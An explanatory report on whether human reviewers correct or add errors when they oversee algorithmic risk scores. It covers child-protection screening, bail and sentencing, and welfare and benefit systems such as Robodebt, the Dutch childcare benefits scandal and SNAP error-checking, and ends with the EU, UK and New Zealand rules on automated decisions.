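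Grimon and Mills think the score helped even teams that didn't follow it, because it saved them from piecing together a family's history and left them free to think about what was new. The notes give this some support. With the tool, teams mentioned siblings or custody 4 percentage points more often, and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" 4 points more often. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which the notes recorded some uncertainty. The trial can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded people to consider the past.

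Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the rates were similar. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group may have as few as 23 once they are divided by score and by access to the tool. The researchers found no sign of more harm to the Black children whom teams with the tool left alone, but the numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

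### Comparing the teams with an algorithm that decided nothing

The trial compares workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. It can't directly compare either group with the algorithm alone, because the algorithm didn't decide any family's case by itself. The law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the score, and forbids one when the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

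To estimate what the algorithm would have done in the workers' place, Grimon and Mills assumed that it would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, the same share that the workers investigated. They then sorted the children whose teams had no tool according to what the workers had done and what the algorithm would have done.

| Workers' decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm to the child if the algorithm had decided |
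|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Same as observed |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | Same as observed |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | Assumed to be no worse than observed |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | Observed harm, minus an assumed benefit from the investigation |

The third row favors the algorithm by assuming that every investigation the algorithm would have skipped was unnecessary. For the fourth row, the researchers tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped, because the true benefit is unknown. If a child's harm score was 0.8 and the assumed benefit was 0.5, they entered 0.3. They never let a score fall below that of a child with no hospital visits.

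Even with this generous treatment, the algorithm did worse on average than the teams with the tool if an investigation was assumed to reduce harm by less than one standard deviation. With larger assumed benefits, the two did about equally well. One standard deviation would be a large reduction, since children in foster care differ from other children on the index by about half that much.

However, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. *Better Together?* concludes in its abstract that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this estimate supports. It would be safer to say that the teams probably did at least as well as the algorithm would have done. The paper's best case for the algorithm may also understate how well it could have done, because it doesn't allow for the possibility that some investigations do harm, perhaps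 by frightening parents away from doctors. If they do, children in the third row might have been better off without an investigation.

The teams were also compared with a fairly weak algorithm. It couldn't read the allegation because the text never reached the state's servers. A program that could read the call notes might close some of the gap, so the teams' advantage over this tool is little evidence of how they would compare with that one.

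A second calculation tests whether the teams should have followed the score slightly more often. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it (p = 0.07 for the difference). An automatic rule to investigate every child who scored 20 might have protected some of the first group, but teams with the tool had already found most of the children such a rule would have caught. Following the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers' decisions did. That estimate needs fewer assumptions because it covers only who would have been investigated, not what would have happened to them afterward.

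### Listening to the meetings

Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, used a similar tool from the same developers and let researchers film them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, with the score available for some of them. The scores changed the final decision twice.

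In both cases, the team had planned not to investigate and then saw a high score. One was an ambiguous report of physical abuse with a score of 16. The other was an allegation of sexual abuse with a score of 20, involving a child who already had another open report. Otherwise, the workers carried on much as before. When a score matched their own judgment, they said it "makes sense" and did not question it. Scores in the middle of the range, such as a 12 that one worker called "a very neutral number", did not help with a yes-or-no decision.

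When a score clashed with their view, workers looked for what was wrong with the tool. They said that it gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or that it didn't account for the child now living with someone else. Some of these criticisms were fair. The tool didn't take the current allegation into account, and a high score for past troubles that the agency had already investigated is a weak reason to investigate again. But workers who look for faults only in scores they disagree with will keep their own mistakes as well as correct the tool's. Some also wrongly thought that a parent's criminal record affected the score, and a few admitted that they hadn't read the training material properly.

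Eiermann and colleagues had no information on what later happened to the children, so they could not tell how many of the rejected scores were right. They also filmed workers soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers may have behaved differently on camera.

It is unclear why similar tools seem to have reduced injuries in one Colorado county and barely changed decisions in another. In both studies, decisions didn't follow the score. The benefit in the trial by Grimon and Mills came from a change in what the teams discussed, which can't be measured by counting the decisions people reversed after seeing a score. When teams see the score may also matter. Teams in the trial saw it before they deliberated, while teams in Douglas County were supposed to reach a view first, so they already had an opinion to defend when they looked at the score. Deciding first gives people their own view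 to compare with a wrong score, but it may also keep a useful score from shaping the discussion. Nobody has tested this in child protection by varying the order.

### Judges who override

Judges have far more independence than hotline workers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied predicted less accurately than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. Such overrides add errors whenever the algorithm is right more than half the time.

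The researchers used the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people detained by strict judges would have behaved if released. They could do this because cases reach judges more or less by chance, and some judges release many more people than others.

The other 10 per cent of judges, who had the same power to override the algorithm as the rest, beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information about the case that the algorithm didn't have. They were also less likely to overreact to a striking event.

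Errors are harder to identify in sentencing, because a sentence can have more than one purpose. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac, examined what happened when judges in Virginia began to see predictions of reoffending. People with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. If the purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, these overrides were mistakes. Many judges would answer that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, and that the score doesn't measure blame.

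Other court studies found overrides that are harder to defend. Cheng and Chouldechova describe Alex Albright's work on bail in Kentucky, where the policy recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants at the same risk level. For moderate-risk defendants, judges overrode the recommendation of release without a money bond more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties were also more willing to follow the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. As a result, racial gaps grew after Kentucky began using the algorithm.

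Maryland's courts had a fault similar to the one in Allegheny. People made arithmetical errors when they worked out the sentences that official guidelines recommended, and Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied how judges responded. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but became more lenient towards violent offenders when the recommendations were mistakenly lenient. Like the hotline workers, they corrected one kind of error much better than the other.

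### Why hotline workers might do better, and whether caseworkers would

Child protection and the courts differ in so many ways that no one can be sure which differences matter. Some explanations fit the evidence better than others, and an agency could check whether the conditions they describe are similar to those its own reviewers work under.

The best-supported explanation for why some reviewers improve on an algorithm is that they have information it lacks. Hotline workers in both states knew what the caller had alleged, and in Allegheny they could also see the records that the tool had processed incorrectly. The bail study compares judges who worked with the same algorithm, which a comparison between child protection and the courts can't do. The judges who outperformed the algorithm made better use of information it didn't have.

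This applies to benefit claims only where reviewers use information the program lacks. An agency can find out whether they do by listing the documents the program never reads and checking how often reviewers opened them in a sample of decisions.

Time probably matters, since reviewers can't use information they have no time to read. Allegheny workers spent 25 to 35 minutes on each call and its paperwork. The Douglas County teams averaged 12 minutes a report, while bail hearings in many US courts last only a few minutes. In the Colorado trial, the benefits were concentrated in cases that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, but those cases were also more difficult, so the extra time may not have been the cause. A team of five that spends 12 minutes on a case uses an hour of staff time. A benefits agency might spend that long before it stops a family's payments or accuses someone of fraud,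 but it is unlikely to do so for every routine application.

Group discussion is a less convincing explanation. It may well have helped in Colorado, where Grimon and Mills found that larger teams reduced some disparities more. But they did not assign people to teams at random, and they detected no effect of team size on harm. In Allegheny, individual workers compensated for wrong scores without a team, and a supervisor approved only some of their decisions. A benefits agency that can't afford panels therefore needn't give up on review.

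Feedback doesn't explain much either. Hotline workers, much like judges, get incomplete feedback, because they may never learn what happens to a family they leave alone. The Colorado tool's benefits were about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, so they didn't seem to depend on learning over time. Caseworkers could get better feedback than either group from claims that auditors have already checked.

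The remaining condition is whether the score predicts what the reviewer has to decide. The Colorado tool predicted foster care, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would do any good. A child with a score of 20 may have been investigated last month, and another investigation might not help. Because the prediction differed from the decision, the teams had something useful to add. The two are closer at a bail hearing, where the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or commit a crime is close to what the judge has to decide. They differ widely again in sentencing, but there judges may rely on their views about blame, which data cannot prove right or wrong.

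How much a reviewer can add depends on the type of benefit decision. A fraud score shows roughly that a claim resembles earlier ones that turned out badly, which leaves an investigator plenty to find out. Assessing how much home care someone needs is similar. An eligibility program, by contrast, produces the decision the law requires, so a reviewer can contribute only by noticing when its data or rules are wrong.

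Motives may also differ. Hotline workers and the tool's designers broadly share the goal of finding children in danger. None of the child-protection studies recorded the workers' political views, and a family's right to be left alone may not divide people along party lines the way an immigrant's right to support does. Reviewers with the time and documents to correct an algorithm could also use them to justify the answer they preferred.

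## What the records of benefit agencies show

The override rate is the easiest figure on human review to get from an agency. It sets an upper limit on how much difference the reviewers can have made, but careful and careless offices can have the same rate.

An office's override rate alone doesn't show whether its reviewers are correcting errors. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 claims and override 100 recommendations. In the first, the algorithm is almost perfect and the reviewers read every file. In the second, the algorithm is wrong in a fifth of cases, and the reviewer rejects every hundredth recommendation to appear diligent and approves the rest without reading the files.

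| | Override rate | Algorithm's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful office | 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Idle office | 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 80 | 2,060 |

The override rate limits how many errors reviewers can correct. Reviewers who override 1 per cent of recommendations can't lower the share of wrong decisions by more than one percentage point. If an audit finds that the algorithm is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the reviewers have corrected at most one in 20 of its errors.

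An audit would also quickly distinguish these two offices, provided it covered the recommendations that reviewers accepted. In a random sample of 200 accepted files from each office, an auditor should find about 40 errors in the idle office and probably none in the careful one. Appeals are easier to count but harder to interpret. If half of them succeed, the office may be refusing people carelessly, or only people with the strongest cases may be appealing.

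Records of time per case can show that a reviewer isn't reading the files. If a file takes five minutes to read and the reviewer typically decides in 40 seconds, the reviewer is not reading it. Longer times are much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, because it can be open on the screen while the reviewer does something else.

An agency can measure the correction rate directly by planting errors. If it adds 100 wrong recommendations to the normal workload and reviewers catch 50, it knows the rate to within about 10 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble the algorithm's real ones, because reviewers can be good at catching mistyped figures but poor at catching misapplied rules, as Beck and colleagues found.

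### Fewer than 1 in 100 profiles changed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes its role as advising caseworkers. The algorithm turned jobseekers' answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire into a score and a profile. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The algorithm put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

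The third profile closed off most of the job centres' programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that jobseekers had no right to appeal against it. The counsellor was therefore the main safeguard. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that counsellors changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles.

The job centres were dissatisfied with the algorithm, so its quality probably doesn't explain such a low rate. In the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites, 44 per cent of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Opinions are weaker evidence than an audit of the profiles would be, but it is hard to believe that staff who thought so little of the program agreed with it more than 99 times in 100.

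Polish counsellors may have had good reasons not to override the algorithm. HIIG reports that the rules made a profile difficult to change. Money was also short. In 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received help from one of these programmes, so a counsellor who moved someone into a better profile might have had nothing to offer them. *How Context Matters*, a study of how the counsellors oversaw the algorithm, finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself shaped what they did, in addition to the mental limits that make people rely too much on machines. It argues that earlier research concentrated on those limits.

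The override rate may also miss some disagreement. A counsellor who expected the system to assign the wrong profile could have steered the jobseeker towards a different one of the 22 answers, and the records would show no override. The government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. The ruling rested on procedural data-protection grounds, so it didn't settle how accurate the profiles were.

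Override rates can look very different when a tool's mistakes are obvious. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most working-age benefits in Great Britain, used one such tool on disability benefit applications from 2020 to 2024. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Big Issue* (2025), staff had to correct 65 per cent of cases. The group describes the tool as determining eligibility, but the phrase "match rate" in its figures suggests a simpler task, such as matching the condition a claimant typed in to a standard list. If so, staff would need no special training to notice an error such as "slipped disc" matched to a skin disease. The other 35 per cent count as correct matches, but if that only means that staff did not change them, the figure includes any errors they missed.

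### What Dutch officials saw

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's model gave each application a risk score, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the official received no information about why the model had scored a family as high risk. Without that information, a reviewer can't check what the score is based on. If the score is high because the applicant isn't Dutch, the reviewer sees only that the family is "high risk" and starts looking for something wrong.

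Parents' claims often did contain a fault, such as a missing signature or a small contribution they hadn't paid. Under its strict reading of the law, the tax authority could then demand the whole year's benefit back. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed both this all-or-nothing approach, which the courts upheld for years, and officials' practice of treating whole groups of parents as suspects. In some investigations, officials stopped payments to everyone who used a particular childcare agency before examining each family's case.

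Better review of the algorithm would therefore have prevented only part of the harm. An official who applied the rule as the tax authority understood it would still have ruined a family over a trivial mistake. That decision was correct by the agency's own standard, so it would not have shown up as an error in an override rate or an internal audit. The scandal seems to have made other Dutch civil servants warier of algorithms.

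Amsterdam piloted Smart Check to choose welfare applications for investigation more fairly. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes how the program calculated a risk score from municipal records, including addresses, family composition, income, assets and past claims. The program labelled high-risk applications as worth investigating and sent them to staff. The society says the program disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to object.

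Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined the city's data and gave a slightly different account in 2025. They reported that engineers had corrected an early bias against migrants, but that in the live pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The two accounts disagree about immigrants, but in both the model treated groups unequally. The city ended the pilot.

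Staff who investigate one application at a time can't easily notice such a bias, because finding it requires comparing flagged files with similar ones that the program didn't flag. Staff never see the unflagged files, and each flagged file may contain a plausible reason for suspicion.

### Choosing whom to review in Britain

The DWP's earlier tools also disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and people from outside the UK, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. In early 2024, the department's own analysis of a model used to detect fraud in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, found disparities by age, disability and nationality.

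The department usually replies that its staff make the final decision. That may protect a wrongly selected claimant from losing money, but it doesn't undo the selection. Suppose that 21 per cent of claims have payment errors, among disabled claimants and others alike. A model selects 1,200 out of 10,000 disabled claimants for review but only 600 out of 10,000 others, and its choices within each group are no better than random. Even if reviewers never made a mistake, they would still review 948 disabled people with correct payments, compared with 474 others. They would also find 252 errors among disabled claimants and 126 among the rest. If the next model were trained on those totals, without allowing for the number of reviews, it would wrongly treat disabled people as twice as likely to have errors.

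In 2026 the DWP began testing a machine-learning model that selects Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. Staff then examine each selected claim and decide whether to change the payment. The department keeps some of the model's criteria secret to stop people gaming them. It says the review programme has saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments.

The Administrative Fairness Lab reports that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, and that the other 79 per cent put people through what it calls needless stress. The 21 per cent figure is for the review programme, not the new model. Whether it is low depends on how often a random sample of claims would contain errors. If the rate were 20 per cent, the department's method of selecting claims would be nearly worthless. If it were 5 per cent, reviewers would be finding about four times as many errors as they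 would by picking claims at random.

A good trial would therefore send reviewers a mix of model-selected and randomly drawn claims, without telling them which were which. Reviewers who know that a computer picked a claim may search it harder, which would make the model's choices look better than they are. The random claims would also show what the model misses. IBTimes UK quotes the department's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, as saying that it would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected, but the department needs something to compare the model with to judge that.

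### When the check came after the harm

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed fraud. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, citing the news site Proof News, reports that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

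The agency also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had played a part, and concluded that slightly under half were wrong. This is a rare comparison from real records between decisions with and without a person involved, and it suggests that human involvement helped. But the two groups of cases probably differed from the start, since the system may have decided the simplest ones alone. Staff also let through thousands of false accusations, so they were not a reliable safeguard.

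Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with tax office records. Entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year, so the scheme spread that total evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would calculate that the person had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits.

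Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers, before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips to disprove the computer's calculation. The government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and in 2023 the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal". Adding a human reviewer at the end of the process would have helped only if the reviewer had asked for the payslips, because an official instructed to accept the averaged income would have approved the same debts.

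In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for parents who appeared from travel records to have left the country for good. The records contained errors that a phone call would have revealed. Polish Express, a Polish-language news site, retells cases from the Guardian. One family never boarded their flight because a child had a seizure at check-in. A widow went abroad to collect her husband's remains, and the system had no record of her return.

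Of the 23,794 parents whom HMRC checked, 17,048 were entitled to the money and just over 1,100 were not. More than 5,500 cases were still open. HMRC had been wrong in about 94 per cent of the cases it had resolved. It could have easily caught many of these errors by checking its own payroll records, where parents who were working in Britain usually appeared. HMRC had done this in a pilot, but dropped the check when it expanded the scheme.

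These three agencies eventually corrected many of the errors, but only after people had lost income or received demands for money. A reviewer who reinstates a payment in January has corrected the decision, but the family has gone without the money since October. An override rate based only on final decisions would include that correction in the same way as one made before anyone missed a payment.

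### American states turn to AI to find food-stamp errors

US states are now adopting algorithms that check cases before payment. The federal government has always paid the full cost of food stamps, while states decide who gets them. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, a state will have to pay 5 per cent of the cost of benefits if its payment error rate reaches 6 per cent, 10 per cent if it reaches 8 per cent, and 15 per cent if it reaches 10 per cent. USDA (2026) announced a national error rate of 10.62 per cent for the 2025 fiscal year, which amounts to $10.1 billion.

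The charges begin in October 2027, or later for states with rates of at least 13.33 per cent. A bill before the Senate would postpone the start by a year and later raise the top share to 20 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026). The version that the House passed would leave the current law on the charges unchanged.

Florida's error rate is 12.97 per cent, which could cost it $1 billion. Its legislature has set aside $4 million for AI to find errors and given officials until September 1 to choose a supplier. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reports that seven Democratic members of Congress objected to the haste. The hurry is understandable, because the software would pay for itself if it raised the state's chance of avoiding the charge by 0.4 percentage points.

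Other states already have systems running. Michigan's MiCARA checks cases for errors and inconsistencies before approval, and an eligibility specialist makes the decision. Blake reports that the system carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, less than $9 a review if that total covers all of them. The state hasn't disclosed how often the system flags a case wrongly. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the ACLU of Michigan, a civil-liberties group, wants to know whether the system makes more mistakes on complicated applications or on applications from people whose first language isn't English.

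Nevada spent about $1 million on a program from the software company SAS that gives cases a risk score. SAS says the program helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the program hasn't led to any wrongful denials or delays, but someone would have to audit the denials to confirm that. Neither claim shows how many of the program's flags staff dismissed or how many they should have dismissed.

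### A simulation with reviewers who add no errors

In the absence of field results, the best estimate of what such tools could do comes from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the November 2026 simulation. A caseworker has already decided the claim, and an experienced colleague rechecks it before the money goes out. The simulation compares three ways to direct that colleague's attention:

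- A risk model ranks whole cases, and the reviewer searches the likeliest ones for errors. Each part of a case takes 10 minutes to check, and the reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of finding and correcting the errors there.
- A language model reads the documents and flags a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Checking a flag takes five minutes, and the reviewer corrects 80 per cent of the real errors.
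- The reviewer checks the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches cases that have no flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 per cent, the risk model alone brought 25 below that level, the flags alone brought 19, and the combination brought 26. Where both the risk model and the combination reached the target, the risk model typically took about seven times as much staff time. Flags work poorly on their own in places like Massachusetts because many errors there leave no trace in the documents. If an applicant never mentions a second job, for example, the file contains nothing for a language model to flag.

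Flags cost little in the simulation partly because it assumes that they take half as long to check and lead to more corrections. It also assumes that the AI detects 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 per cent of its flags are right. Nobody has tested these rates on real case files. Depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect in the simulation, flags alone could rescue anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions.

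The simulated reviewers never turn a correct payment into a wrong one, so their harmful override rate is zero. Allowing for such mistakes would change the results little as long as most flags are right. Out of 100 flags, 80 point to real errors, and reviewers correct 64 of them. If they wrongly acted on a quarter of the 20 false flags, they would add only five errors. But if only 20 flags in 100 were right, reviewers working at the same rates would correct 16 errors and add 20. The false-flag rate is therefore the most important figure for judging Michigan's system, and Michigan has not disclosed it.

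States will find it hard to tell from their official error rates whether review is working, because those rates come from small samples. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) puts the average standard error at about 1.1 percentage points. If better review lowered a state's true rate by 1.5 points from one year to the next, the official rate would still have about a one-in-six chance of rising, given that much noise in both years. A state could learn more about whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the cases they review.

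### Which errors the penalties reward

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. It excludes errors of $58 or less for eligible households, and it excludes people whom the state wrongly refused any benefits. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that pays $10 million in benefits, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 too much to eligible ones, and underpays others by $100,000. The state's error rate is 6 per cent.

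States do not necessarily gain by refusing people. Corinth (2026) points out in *Paying for Payment Errors* that each household paid the right amount adds to total benefits and so lowers the error rate. Adding a household helps the state if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate.

His formula can be used to compare how much a reviewer's corrections are worth to the state. At an error rate of 10 per cent, each extra dollar of benefits offsets 10 cents of error. The table applies this to a monthly benefit or error of $200.

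| What the reviewer does | Change in counted errors | Change in benefits paid | Worth to the state, in dollars of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops an overpayment of $200 | −$200 | −$200 | $180 |
| Makes up an underpayment of $200 | −$200 | +$200 | $220 |
| Reverses a wrongful denial of $200 | None | +$200 | $20 |
| Refuses a $200 claim that has a one-in-four chance of being ineligible | −$50 on average | −$200 | $30 |

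Under the law, correcting an underpayment is worth slightly more than correcting an overpayment of the same size. But overpayments made up more than 87 per cent of the dollar value of errors in 2025, according to the newsletter Debt Dispatch's *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure*, so most of the money reviewers can usefully identify will be money to take away from recipients.

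The last two rows are more worrying because they show that refusing a claim that is probably valid benefits the state more than reversing a wrongful denial. Three out of four such refusals would be mistakes, yet on average they would improve the official rate. People whose circumstances are hard to verify, such as someone with irregular hours at two jobs, are most at risk, and an AI that looks for inconsistent documents is likely to flag them. A reviewer who can't resolve the flag may ask for more paperwork. If the applicant doesn't send it in time, the state can close the claim without recording a payment error.

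Reviewers also can't reverse denials they never see. Michigan's system checks cases before approval. The simulation used data only on households that received benefits, and its author says it can't establish whether AI would reduce wrongful denials.

The federal government publishes a separate measure that covers refusals and closed cases. In the 2024 fiscal year it stood at 43.81 per cent nationally and 82.30 per cent in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The measure also counts procedural errors, such as a defective notice to someone who was ineligible, so Georgia's figure doesn't mean that the state wrongly refused four people in five. The new charges don't depend on this measure. Congress abolished performance bonuses for states in 2018, and FRAC argues that this left a system that penalises states for payment errors but doesn't reward them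 for reaching people who qualify.

FRAC blames a large fall in the number of people who get food stamps on the pressure on states to lower their error rates. The number of households getting them fell by 9.9 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, and by half in Arizona. Corinth tested this explanation by using quirks in the law's early years, such as the delay in penalties for states with very high error rates, which give some states a stronger reason than others to lower their rates quickly. He found no sign that caseloads fell further in those states, but his method compares states, so it would miss any effect of the penalties that was similar everywhere. The same law also tightened work requirements and removed some refugees' eligibility, which may account for much of the decline.

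## What the law asks of human reviewers and what critics propose

The main laws on automated decisions in the EU, the UK and New Zealand give human reviewers a role in some benefit decisions, but none limits how many errors reviewers may miss or add. Critics' proposals range from making agencies prove that review works to sometimes barring reviewers from overriding the algorithm.

### When a decision counts as automated

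Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows three exceptions. The most useful one for a benefits agency applies when a national or EU law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

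Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the result when an automated decision relies on a contract or on consent. For decisions authorised by law, that law sets the details of the safeguards. An accompanying recital, which helps courts interpret the article, lists human intervention among the safeguards that every such law should include.

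The word "solely" seems to let agencies avoid the rule easily by having someone approve each recommendation, but in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

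By the same reasoning, a benefits recommendation that staff almost never override might count as an automated decision. Counsellors changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the Polish jobseeker profiles, so these would be a good candidate, although a court might treat an agency's own program differently from a score bought from a company. But careful reviewers of a very accurate algorithm would also agree with it nearly every time. An agency that wanted to avoid the ruling could encourage a few arbitrary overrides, which would make its decisions worse.

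The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Agencies may take significant decisions this way if they tell the people affected about them and let those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, as many disability benefit decisions do. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Someone who approves files without reading them should not count as meaningfully involved, but a reviewer who studies every file probably does, even if he adds more errors than he removes.

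### The AI Act's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act goes further and covers programs that only advise a caseworker. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a program that recommends a decision on unemployment benefit, one that flags applications for a fraud investigation, and a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim.

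A program that only summarises medical reports is exempt, as long as the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A busy caseworker may fail to meet this condition by reading only the summary.

The current text of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or override it in any particular situation. Suppliers must also help them stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Act calls automation bias.

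People can be aware of automation bias without overcoming it. The Italian and German professionals in the European experiment followed an algorithm just as readily after a warning that it might lead them to discriminate. The Act also names no other cognitive bias and has no matching provision about people who reject good advice. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots, rejecting good advice did more damage than following bad advice.

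The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, whereas a benefits agency can leave a refusal to one reviewer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell claimants that they are subject to a high-risk system. An inspector could check most of this from job descriptions and training records. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily show whether the oversight is effective. An inspector would need cases with known answers to find out how many errors the reviewers catch.

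These duties don't bind benefits agencies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that introduces an eligibility program in November 2027 could run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before having to meet Article 14.

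The same regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

### Decisions without a reviewer in New Zealand

By contrast, New Zealand's parliament passed a law in May 2026, effective 1 July, that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make any decision under specified provisions of social security law, "with appropriate safeguards". The ministry said this would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

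The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a disclosure statement written before the bill passed, describes how the ministry planned to use the power. At least once a year, it would ask people on certain benefits to confirm the information it holds about them. The system would continue the benefit at the same rate if they confirmed it, and suspend the benefit if they didn't reply in time. A member of staff would look at the case if someone said the information was wrong. Staff would also look at some cases where the information seemed suspiciously unchanged, such as when a person had declared no change in income or in housing or disability costs for three years.

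This puts people where their judgement seems most useful and saves them from approving thousands of routine renewals. The automatic suspensions are more worrying, because people who don't reply may be in hospital or have moved house, and the system treats them the same as people who no longer qualify. The ministry planned to give at least 20 working days' notice where practicable and, for most benefits, to cancel the payment after eight weeks without a reply. British parents who wrongly lost child benefit in 2025 could often have cleared up the mistake in a phone call, and a short call before each suspension might prevent similar errors here.

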